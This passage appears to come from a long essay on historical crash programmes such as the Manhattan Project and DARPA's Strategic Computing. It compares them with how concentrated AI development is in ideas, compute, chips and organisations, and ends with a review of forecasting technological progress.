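Levin and Maas think DARPA wrongly believed that it had reached the runway. DARPA had a timeline and a diagram of how the parts would fit together, but a plan is not enough unless completing its parts would achieve the goal. Nobody knew how to give the software the huge amount of common-sense knowledge that its designers thought it needed.

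Poor management is another possible explanation. *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that the programme's goals kept changing and that officials tried at least eight times to impose a management scheme. After about 1990 the programme became part of a wider effort on supercomputers. Its budget was also small. Levin and Maas put spending at about $100 million a year, which as a share of GDP was less than a hundredth of the Manhattan Project's peak. The disappointing result therefore does not show what a true crash programme would have achieved, though more money would probably not have supplied the missing ideas.

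The review also warns against calling Strategic Computing a failure, because the programme had too many aims for any simple measure of success, and benefits can take decades to appear. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, reports that the programme's veterans disagreed about its goals, methods and achievements, though most thought it had made a historic contribution to computing. *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, Bowen's review of that book, points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same period with almost no funding. However, Berners-Lee could build on the internet, which had already received decades of public money.

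### The lasting effects of wartime research

A programme can also affect technologies that it never set out to speed up. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, used data on all OSRD-funded inventions to study the places where the work was done. They found that wartime funding set off the growth of technology clusters across the United States, with more high-tech businesses and jobs. The effects lasted until at least the 1970s, and the clusters seem to have sustained themselves as firms and skilled workers gathered where others already were.

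MIT alone received 23 percent of OSRD's research spending, and the top ten universities together received more than 60 percent. OSRD chose institutions that were already strong, and some of those places would probably have grown anyway, so it is hard to know how much of their later success came from the money. The study also measures that later success, rather than the time saved on radar or penicillin. A government that wanted regional technology industries might judge a programme a success even if it missed its technical goal.

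### The problem of hindsight

These cases are not a random sample, because people remember Apollo and the Manhattan Project for succeeding and Strategic Computing for promising so much. Nobody has assembled a full list of crash programmes to calculate a success rate from. *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) argues that people tend to pick the wrong example even from the Second World War, and that OSRD's broad collection of projects is a better model for some modern problems.

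A fairer test would follow everything OSRD funded, because its officials chose the projects before they knew the results. Even then, much of the evidence comes from participants who had their own views on how governments should fund science. The four programmes that Gross and Sampat examine closely are not a random sample of OSRD's work either, because the two chose them to show a range of approaches.

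Hindsight also makes surface area look easier to judge than it was. After a programme succeeds, a historian can list its tasks and say that engineers only had to complete them. But OSRD's leaders were divided over whether to fund fission research. When Bush briefed President Roosevelt in October 1941, he admitted that the case for a bomb was based on laboratory experiments and that separating uranium on a large scale might not work. By contrast, the chemists who promised synthetic penicillin within months were too optimistic. Levin and Maas's signs would be more convincing if someone used them to predict the outcomes of unfinished programmes.

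Gross and Sampat cite an argument by the economist David Mowery and two colleagues that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each also benefited from having a specific goal and a single customer, the government. Clean energy, by contrast, has to suit millions of buyers who already own other equipment. A crash programme might well produce a better battery, but it would have much less control over how quickly people adopted it.

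### How large an American AI project could be

In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China made a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI its top recommendation. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated how much compute such a project could gather, without arguing for or against one. They assumed that the government would start the project, pool private companies' computing resources, and spend about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at their peaks.

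They concluded that the project could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That was around 500 times the largest run known when they wrote and 10,000 times the one for OpenAI's GPT-4. One of their two calculations started from NASA's peak budget of about 0.8 percent of GDP, equal to $244 billion a year in 2025. (Levin and Maas give 0.4 percent for Apollo, probably because NASA had other programmes as well.) They assumed three years of spending at that level, with 80 percent going on hardware whose performance per dollar improves by 30 percent a year. The chips would then run for 100 days at 40 percent of their full speed, using less precise arithmetic that doubles the rate:

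*0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP*

The other calculation extended the trend in the chip company Nvidia's sales and assumed that the project could use most of the hardware in the United States. This gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and a run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. On this projection, American companies would spend an average of $230 billion a year on hardware even without a national project, so the government would mainly be pooling computers that companies were going to buy anyway. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest developer four to five times as much compute, which puts it about a year ahead.

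Berg and Ho expect chips to be a tighter limit than electricity. The project's hardware would need 7.4 gigawatts, compared with New York City's average use of 5.7, but energy companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could use emergency powers to give the project priority for equipment. Epoch AI's earlier *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that the data centre campuses then under discussion for 2030 could power training runs of between 10²⁸ and 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The national project would come close to the top of that range, and Berg and Ho estimate the overall gain at about two years.

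That is a gain in compute, and the gain in what AI systems can do might be smaller. Developers usually need a series of experiments before a much larger training run, and Berg and Ho suggest this may be one reason OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected. They also assume ample money and political support, and leave out the effect of so much extra demand on chip prices. A war over Taiwan might persuade the government to start such a project, but would also make it harder for Nvidia to supply the chips.

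## Is AI development concentrated or diffuse?

AI development is concentrated in some respects and diffuse in others. A few companies build the most capable models, and they depend on even fewer chip suppliers. But those companies compete with one another, no government directs their work, and rivals often match a new model within months. The underlying ideas are harder to classify because they came from many laboratories, but just two ideas may account for most of the measured progress.

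### Backpropagation and the 2012 image contest

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of many simple calculating units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes these weights so that the network gives better answers. Backpropagation is the standard way to work out the changes. It starts from the error in the output and goes back through the layers, calculating how much each weight contributed to that error.

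Several people invented backpropagation independently. Jürgen Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) traces the first explicit and efficient version to a 1970 master's thesis by Seppo Linnainmaa, which did not mention neural networks. Paul Werbos described a use in neural networks in 1981. David Parker and Yann LeCun each published related work in 1985, and a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized the method. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), Rumelhart's group learned of Parker's work only after making the discovery themselves, and Werbos's work got little attention until Parker found it. Hinton agreed in an interview quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) that many people had invented the method before him. His own contribution was to show that a network trained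 this way learns useful internal representations.

Backpropagation is therefore a clear case of multiple discovery, and losing any one of its inventors would probably have made little difference by the mid-1980s. But machine learning researchers later lost interest in it, and it became dominant only once they had far more data and faster computers.

Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, showed this in 2012. They entered a contest in which programs had to name the objects in photographs, with five guesses for each. Their network, AlexNet, failed on 15.3 percent of the photographs, compared with 26.2 percent for the next-best entry. The winning error rate had been 28.2 percent in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011. By AI Impacts' method, AlexNet was only about three years ahead of the earlier trend, though two contests are a weak basis for a trend.

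AlexNet combined parts that already existed. LeCun had trained similar networks to read handwritten digits in 1989, another team had collected the 1.2 million labelled photographs it was trained on, and it ran on graphics cards made for video games. Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland had won smaller image contests in 2011 with networks trained on graphics cards. Without AlexNet, someone else would probably have had a similar success within a year or two.

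### The transformer and scaling laws

In the mid-2010s, many of the best language systems were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one word at a time and carry forward a summary of what they have read. In 2017 eight researchers at Google published a different design, the transformer, which uses a method called attention to relate each word directly to the other words in a passage. During training it can process all those words at once, so engineers can spread the work over many chips. A group in Montreal had added attention to an older kind of translation system in 2014. The Google team removed the older parts and built the whole network around attention.

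Scaling laws describe how a model improves as it gets larger and trains on more data. Researchers at Baidu published evidence of regular patterns in 2017, and a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan published the best-known early laws for language models in 2020. Google DeepMind, then called DeepMind, revised them in 2022. Its version gives a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, as:

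*L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β*

*N* is the number of weights, *D* is the amount of training data and *E* is the error that no model could remove. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so a developer with a fixed budget must choose between a larger model and more data. Kaplan's team had favoured larger models. DeepMind found that developers should increase both in equal proportion, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla.

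Scaling laws gave companies a reason to spend money on larger models, because a developer could train small models, fit the curve and estimate how much better a much larger one would be. The laws predict loss, but not what a model with a given loss will be able to do.

### How much progress came from a few ideas

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated how quickly better methods had reduced the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. They collected results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on how well they predicted standard collections of text, and fitted a scaling law in which a given amount of compute achieves more each year. They found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

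Extended from 2014 to 2023, that rate means that better methods were worth about 22,000 times as much compute. Actual compute grew about a million times over the same period. Ho and colleagues attributed between 60 and 95 percent of the improvement in performance to scale and the rest to algorithms. They estimated that the transformer alone was worth 7.2 times as much compute. Because gains multiply, they compared them using logarithms:

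*log 7.2 / log 22,000 ≈ 20 percent*

By this estimate, the transformer was a major advance but accounted for only a fifth of the progress in algorithms. The rest seemed to come from a steady accumulation of improvements, though the method could not measure most of them individually or separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replaced the components of a small modern transformer one at a time with older versions and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers, suggested that the modern design would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM. When they tested all the changes together,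 the gain was only 7.9-fold, because the improvements partly overlapped.

That left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so the researchers also trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. At a fairly high loss, which even small models can reach, it needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, and at a lower loss it needed 29 times less. Reverting the other components to older versions barely changed how quickly transformers improved with scale.

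Gundlach and colleagues then extended these curves to about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute used to train a typical notable model in 2023. They also added an estimate for the move from Kaplan's scaling law to DeepMind's.

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale | Share of the gain, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| From Kaplan's scaling law to DeepMind's | 3.7 times | 16% |
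| All other changes they included | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 times | 100% |

Their total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000. But even if other improvements made up the whole difference, the first two changes would still account for about 72 percent of the larger total on a logarithmic scale. By these estimates, the ideas behind AI's progress are very concentrated.

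### Steady progress from a single invention

Ho and colleagues' steady average is compatible with this result. Suppose that an LSTM's loss, apart from the part no model can remove, falls in proportion to *C^−a* as compute *C* increases, and a transformer's falls in proportion to *C^−b*, with *b* larger than *a*. The amount by which the transformer reduces the need for compute is then proportional to:

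*C^(1 − a/b)*

The compute used to train notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year. If the exponent is 0.35, the transformer's advantage grows by a factor of 4.1^0.35, or about 64 percent a year, even if nobody improves the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues found much the same effect. In a series of ever-larger modern transformers, efficiency rose by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers.

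The gains from better algorithms depend on how much computing a developer can afford. A company with a large computing budget gets much more out of the transformer than a university laboratory does. Researchers may also miss a good idea if it helps only at a scale they cannot afford to test. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms have no effect until developers have enough compute to use them. In that case, only a few companies would benefit from good ideas, however many people had them.

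The main weakness is that Gundlach and colleagues trained models with fewer than 30 million weights and extrapolated to runs using about 100,000 times as much compute. Kaplan's team had gone wrong partly by basing its scaling law on small models. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the estimated difference between the two slopes by 25 percent in each direction, the two largest changes still accounted for most of the total. But they found little earlier work on how LSTMs scale, and a better-tuned LSTM might reduce the gap.

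### The contribution of better data

Better training data is another explanation for the gains. In Epoch AI's later reappraisal, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. His best guess is that better software now reduces the need for compute about tenfold each year, though he thinks anything from 2 to 50 times is plausible. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, and the two models' designs do not look different enough to explain that. He credits Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) with the best case for data. But Millidge thought changes in algorithms were becoming more important again by mid-2025, partly because reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, had begun to work well.

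Patel and Han tested the argument in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They trained small models using different combinations of publicly known model designs and public text collections, both from 2019 to 2025. Newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The earliest design was GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so the experiment left out the change from LSTMs to transformers that dominates Gundlach and colleagues' results. The gain from later designs is fairly small in both studies.

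Patel and Han used easy multiple-choice tests and at most 10¹⁹ FLOP for each run. They suspect that selecting data carefully matters less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good. They also argue that many changes to model design were valuable because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit their measure does not capture.

Improving data takes many people to collect, filter and test it, so it resembles what Ord called grind more than insight. If better data explains most recent progress, the ideas behind that progress are more diffuse than Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest. Epoch AI concludes that both data and scale matter and that neither fully accounts for the numbers. AI improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is one reason to think data matters. The evidence that a few ideas dominated is strongest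 for the switch to transformers and much weaker for progress since then.

### Spending and chips

Investment in AI is highly concentrated. Four American companies expect to make $720 billion to $740 billion in capital investments in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is roughly 2.3 percent of US GDP, which is about $32 trillion.

| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 | Approximate share of US GDP |
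|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | 0.7% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205 billion | 0.6% |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | 0.5% |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | 0.4% |

Each company plans to spend at least as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project did at its peak. But this comparison overstates their spending on AI development. Their investments also include warehouses and ordinary computing services, some of the buildings are outside the United States, and many of the AI chips will run existing models for customers instead of training new ones.

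A large part of the money goes to one chip designer, Nvidia. Its data centre sales came to $107.6 billion in its third quarter, as reported in AktienCheck's *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta*, and the largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of that. Google and Amazon also design AI chips, but production is more concentrated than design. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's and Google's. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of the high-speed memory used with them, and every maker of the most advanced chips depends on ASML's lithography machines.

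These suppliers are harder to replace than the high-grade uranium ore of the 1940s was, so governments see chips as a possible way to control AI. But suppliers and buyers depend on each other. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, so even the richest buyers cannot always get what they planned for.

### How far ahead the leaders are

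OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have developed most of the leading models since 2023, and xAI, Meta and several Chinese companies have followed closely at times. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single score for each model. OpenAI's models have had the top score for much of the period since 2023. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, passing OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at 151, but OpenAI later regained first place. The differences in score are often small enough that a different choice of tests could change the order.

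The imitation lag is also short. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best models overall. In January 2026, it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Both estimates predate most of the models released in 2026. By comparison, the Soviet Union was four years behind the United States in developing the atomic bomb.

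A developer that appears to be three months behind the leader on tests may be further behind in practice. Developers can train a model to do well on popular tests without making it equally useful for other work, and followers have an incentive to do so. The lag is also measured from a model's release, although a company may have used the model internally for months before then.

A lag of a few months also matters more in a faster field. If models improve quickly enough, the leader may be able to do important things half a year before anyone else can.

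### How rivals catch up

Publication helped rivals most in the early years. Google published the transformer in full, and OpenAI used it for the first GPT model the following year. Companies now reveal less, but followers can still learn from a release that something is possible, as other governments did from Hiroshima, and they can often guess the general method. OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 without describing the training in detail. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025 and published much of its method.

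Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Kaplan and several of his co-authors on OpenAI's scaling-law paper, including Dario Amodei, left to found Anthropic. All eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper had left Google by 2023, most of them to start companies. A confidentiality agreement can stop researchers from taking documents, but they still remember which approaches failed.

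In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original BERT model's performance and needed only 3 percent of the compute. A company can sometimes distil a rival's model through the same service that customers use. Anthropic alleged in February 2026 that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic competes with these companies, and its allegation does not show how much their models improved. Distillation works best for copying existing abilities, so on its own it is unlikely to put a follower ahead.

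Repeating an old result also gets cheaper. Suppose that better software reduces the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, and that chips improve by 30 percent a year for the same price. After *t* years, the cost is this fraction of the original:

*1 / (3 × 1.3)^t*

A follower would pay about 26 percent of the leader's cost after one year and 7 percent after two. But the factor of three is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that some well-known estimates measure the cost of training a model and others measure the cost of running one, so their apparent agreement is misleading. If much of the gain appears only at large scale, a follower with little compute will save less than this calculation suggests.

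These routes make it easier to match last year's best model than to build this year's. Ideas and abilities spread to many developers, but almost none of them can carry out the most expensive training runs.

### Training across many sites

Inputs could become less concentrated if developers could combine many small groups of chips in different places into one large training run. This is difficult because chips ordinarily exchange information after every training step to keep their copies of the model in agreement, and an internet connection is far slower than the cables inside a data centre.

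A method called DiLoCo, published by Google DeepMind researchers in 2023, reduces the problem. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps, and only then do the sites combine their changes. In the researchers' tests, this cut communication about 500-fold with little loss of quality. Prime Intellect, an American company, used a version of the method in 2024 to train a model with 10 billion weights on computers spread over three continents. In March 2026, a project called Covenant reported training a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text), using computers that participants contributed over the internet. The usual formula gives the size of that run:

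*6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP*

That is about one-fortieth of the compute used for GPT-4, which was then three years old, and less than one eight-hundredth of the compute used for the largest run that Berg and Ho knew of in 2025. Training over the internet therefore works, but at a scale far below the frontier.

Large companies can already train a single model across several of their own data centres, as Google did for the first Gemini models in 2023 and OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. They control all the chips and have fast private connections between sites. Training across sites makes it easier to find enough electricity, but it leaves the same companies in charge. Levin and Maas noted in 2020 that a state AI project could be spread out in a similar way, because computing does not need a single remote site as a physics experiment might.

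### State direction and secrecy

Governments have influenced AI without directing it. Public grants supported research on neural networks, including Hinton's work in Canada, when companies had little interest in them. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and both countries' armed forces buy AI systems. In November 2025 the US government started the Genesis Mission, an AI programme for scientific research that it compared to the Manhattan Project. But private companies pay for most of the leading models and decide what to build. Governments have more control over who can buy the chips than over what researchers do with them.

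AI developers have become more secretive as AI has become more valuable. In 2020, OpenAI published the size of GPT-3 and a good deal about its training. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 gave neither the model's size nor its training compute, citing competition and safety. Epoch AI says missing figures like these are one reason estimates of software progress are so uncertain.

Even so, AI companies cannot hide their work as Groves could. They want customers to use their models, which lets rivals test them, and investors expect to hear about new abilities and spending plans. Developers of open-weight models also release the weights, though often not the training data. Outsiders can therefore find out fairly well what released models can do, but they know much less about how those models were made or what developers have not yet released.

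### A comparison with the Manhattan Project from 2019

Before most of this spending began, the historian Joseph Martin and the philosopher Marta Halina argued in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019) that the comparison fails because the bomb had mature science behind it, a clear technical goal, an unusual gathering of experts, enormous funding and the urgency of a war against Nazi Germany.

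The difference in funding between AI and the Manhattan Project has disappeared. Martin and Halina thought that worldwide funding for AI might match the Manhattan Project's roughly $30 billion, but only over several decades. Amazon alone spent $77.3 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, according to AktienCheck. Even if only half of that went to AI, Amazon spent about as much on it in three months as the United States spent on the whole Manhattan Project.

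Martin and Halina's point about science still holds in part. Researchers do not have a theory of intelligence comparable to the nuclear physics of 1942, and they cannot fully explain how their models produce answers. But companies have used scaling laws to improve AI without such a theory, much as engineers improved steam engines before physicists understood heat. Martin and Halina also thought a crash programme would be risky while the principles remained unknown. That risk has proved smaller than it seemed in 2019, at least for systems that companies can sell.

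The goal of AI development remains unclear. Everyone at the first atomic test knew that the bomb had worked, but researchers still disagree about what would count as AGI. A company can profit greatly from AI without settling that question, but a government that funded a project to build AGI would have trouble deciding when it had finished.

Martin and Halina were also right that AI experts are not all working together. The leading companies have attracted many of the best-known researchers, but they compete with each other for these researchers and pursue different products. American officials and companies now often describe a race with China. This concern is less immediate than the fear of a German bomb was during the Second World War, but it can encourage the same haste.

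Martin and Halina did see one similarity, which is that scientists who build a powerful technology may have little say in how others use it. The Chicago physicists found this when they urged the US government not to drop the bomb on Japan. But Martin and Halina preferred to compare AI with the electrical grid, which private companies built piece by piece and governments later regulated. That comparison suits the adoption of AI better than its development, because many companies are fitting AI into existing products and services, but only a few can afford to train a frontier model.

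### The signs of a runway in 2026

Levin and Maas doubted in 2020 that AI had reached the runway for a crash programme. One reason was that no AI laboratory had multibillion-dollar annual funding, although five technology companies each spent more than $10 billion a year on research and development. Almost none of the leading laboratories claimed to have a roadmap to AGI, and even OpenAI avoided saying firmly that larger versions of existing models would be enough to reach it. There were also no persistent rumours of a secret state project.

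The evidence about funding now points the other way. Levin and Maas estimated that a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about $80 billion a year, which they thought private companies effectively could not afford. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each plan to spend well over that in 2026. Since companies also need chips to serve their existing customers, this spending is better evidence that they expect to make money from AI than that they know how to reach AGI.

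Experts disagree about whether developers already know how to build AGI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI as traditionally understood. He did not publish a plan that outsiders could check, and he had investors to convince. Ilya Sutskever, who helped to build AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, argued in November 2025 that the field had returned to an age of research in which making models larger would not be enough.

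The technical signs are also mixed. One of Levin and Maas's signs is a known relationship between resources and results, which scaling laws provide for loss but not for general intelligence. Another is that small experiments give quick results. They do, but if Gundlach and colleagues are right, the most important improvements may show their value only in large, expensive runs. By Levin and Maas's signs, AI is much closer to a runway than it was in 2020, but the evidence does not show that it has reached one.

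### AI and the atomic bomb compared

The table compares AI in 2026 with the Manhattan Project in its main years, from 1942 to 1945.

| Kind of concentration | Atomic bomb | AI | More concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Fission and the chain reaction were essential, and physicists in several countries knew of both | Transformers and scaling laws may explain most measured gains in efficiency, but better data also matters | Unclear |
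| Organisations | One American project with British help | A few competing companies, with rivals often only months behind | Bomb |
| State direction | One government set the goal, paid for the work and ran it | Companies choose their own goals and pay most of the cost | Bomb |
| Inputs | High-grade uranium ore was scarce, but lower-grade ore could replace it | Very few companies supply advanced chips and the machines to make them | AI |
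| Secrecy | Strict, though Soviet spies obtained many of the details | Companies hide many of their methods but sell their models openly, and some release the weights | Bomb |

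## What does the difference mean for forecasting?

Anyone predicting the atomic bomb in 1941 needed to know whether it would work, whether a government would pay for it and what secret programmes had already achieved. Many firms make solar panels, so no single decision affects prices much, but forecasters don't know whether the past price trend will last or when cheaper panels will change the rest of the economy. AI forecasters face both sets of problems, because a few companies produce most of the progress behind trends that look smooth.

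### Estimates for the first atomic bomb

Early estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed differed by a factor of tens of thousands. According to Ord, the French physicist Francis Perrin published a figure of 44 tons in May 1939, or 13 tons if a surrounding layer reflected neutrons back into the uranium. Less than a year later, the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940) gave a figure of about one pound. Frisch and Peierls were the first to consider fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235. They had too little experience of large chemical plants to estimate the cost reliably, but thought it would not be prohibitive.

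The British MAUD Committee (1941) did estimate the cost. The table compares its forecasts, mostly as Ord gives them, with what happened.

| Quantity | Forecast in 1941 | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the uranium-235 plant | $20 million | At least $870 million | Over 40 times too low |
| Running cost per bomb | $1.4 million | About $97 million | About 70 times too low |
| Uranium-235 in each bomb | 10 kg | 50–60 kg | 5–6 times too low |
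| Energy of the explosion, in TNT | 3,600 tons | About 13,000 tons | About 4 times too low |
| Material for the first bomb | End of 1943 | Summer of 1945 | About a year and a half too early |

The committee's summary gives 1,800 tons of TNT for the bomb's "destructive effect", which would make that error about sevenfold. Even so, its members predicted the size of the explosion far better than the cost. They could work it out from the physics of uranium, but nobody had built an enrichment plant on that scale. They also warned that no small test could prove the main principle, because a bomb needs a minimum amount of material. A government would therefore have to spend most of the money before it knew whether the weapon worked.

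The committee's date was wrong largely because of politics. It allowed two and a half years for work that took four, but about 14 months of that time passed before General Groves took charge of the American project, which then needed a little under three years. The committee had written that any considerable delay in deciding would delay the bomb by the same amount. A forecaster could not have learned from studying uranium that an American official would file the report away without his scientists reading it.

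An accurate estimate of the atomic bomb's cost might have led to a worse forecast of when it would be built. Niels Bohr thought in 1939 that a bomb would require turning the whole United States into a factory. Someone who knew the true cost in 1941 could reasonably have concluded that no government would pay it during a war, but the American government did.

### Estimates for the Soviet bomb

By August 1945 it was widely known that an atomic bomb was possible, and Soviet leaders had strong reasons to want one. American analysts still got the date wrong, and their forecasts became less accurate as they studied the question (Steury, 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*). In October 1946 they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 they doubted that it could come before 1953. In July 1948 a memorandum to the President, the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian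 Atomic Energy Project* (1948), gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible one. The analysts repeated those dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

Soviet secrecy had left the analysts with little information. By March 1948, CIA officers in the field reported that no useful scientific information was coming out of the country. The analysts therefore relied on the Soviet supply of uranium ore, which they thought they could measure. Prewar geological surveys showed very little, and the United States and Britain had bought up the rich deposits elsewhere. But the Soviet Union was already mining poorer but usable ore in the Urals.

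A source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, gave the analysts a strong hint that they were wrong. In early 1947 the works was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. Manufacturers could use such calcium to extract uranium metal from ore, and 30 tons was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium. The analysts decided that the Soviet Union could not have enough ore for a programme of that size, so they discounted the calcium and did not revise their ore estimate. In June 1947 they gave January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb.

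American analysts also used the Manhattan Project as a timetable for the Soviet bomb. It was the only completed bomb programme they could study, but the Soviets had published American results, stolen documents and the knowledge that a bomb would work, none of which the Manhattan Project had when it began. A concentrated technology gives forecasters few precedents, and the first success changes the conditions for everyone who follows. Lack of attention also weakened the American forecasts. The CIA's analysis office produced roughly 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and none was specifically about the Soviet bomb. British intelligence did somewhat better, forecasting a Soviet bomb for January 1951, although it relied on much the same reasoning about ore.

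### Extending a trend

When many organisations contribute to a technology, a forecaster can often ignore what each of them plans and extend the past trend. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles:

*cost = a · Q^−b*

*Q* is total production to date, *a* is the cost of the first unit, and *b* sets how quickly costs fall. If each doubling of total production cuts the unit cost by 20 percent, *b* is about 0.32. After ten doublings, total production has grown about a thousandfold and the unit cost is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, of its starting value.

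Moore's law was originally a prediction by Gordon Moore, later head of the chip company Intel, about the number of transistors on a chip. In its general form, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year:

*cost = c · e^−rt*

Here *c* is the starting cost, *t* is the time in years and *r* is the rate of improvement. If Wright's law is right, government subsidies that raise production also make costs fall faster. If costs depend only on time, buyers might as well wait. But the two laws are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially. If total production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, the cost falls by about 10.6 percent every year, which also fits Moore's law.

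Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six such formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They used hindcasting, which means making a forecast from a past year with only the data available then and comparing it with what happened. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The choice of technology affected the error about ten times as much as the choice of formula. Combining the two laws is unlikely to help much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law's forecast is too high, the other's usually is too, by a similar amount.

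Forecasting errors grow over longer periods. Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents based on the expected error. For 2030, they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, explained this growth by treating costs as a random walk. Each year the cost changes by the average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. Leaving out a correction for short records, the typical error in the logarithm of the cost is:

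*K · √(τ + τ²/m)*

*K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, *τ* is the number of years ahead being forecast, and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term under the root comes from future shocks, and the second from error in estimating the trend. For transistors, *K* was 0.24. With 20 years of data, a typical forecast would be wrong by a factor of about 1.8 after 5 years, 2.5 after 10 and 4.6 after 20.

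Technologies that improved faster also had larger yearly shocks. The cost of transistors fell by about 39 percent a year and the cost of American milk by about 2 percent, and the shocks for milk were less than a tenth as large as those for transistors. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this pattern. If it extends to AI, its very fast progress should make forecasters less confident about any particular date.

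Farmer and Lafond's method works only for technologies that keep improving. They began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power. The first commercial nuclear power station opened in 1956, about when solar cells found their first practical use. Over the following decades, the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States roughly doubled or tripled, while the price of solar modules fell more than 2,000-fold. A forecaster in 1960 had no record from which to tell that solar would keep improving and nuclear would not. For several decades, experts also underestimated American nuclear costs by a factor of about three.

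Steady trends can still be a better guide than exciting research. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* judged the predictions of breakthrough technologies in MIT's magazine *Technology Review* to be poor. It suggests that the editors probably overemphasized new science, and that forecasters should instead watch components, such as computer chips, that improve rapidly for decades.

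### From invention to economic effect

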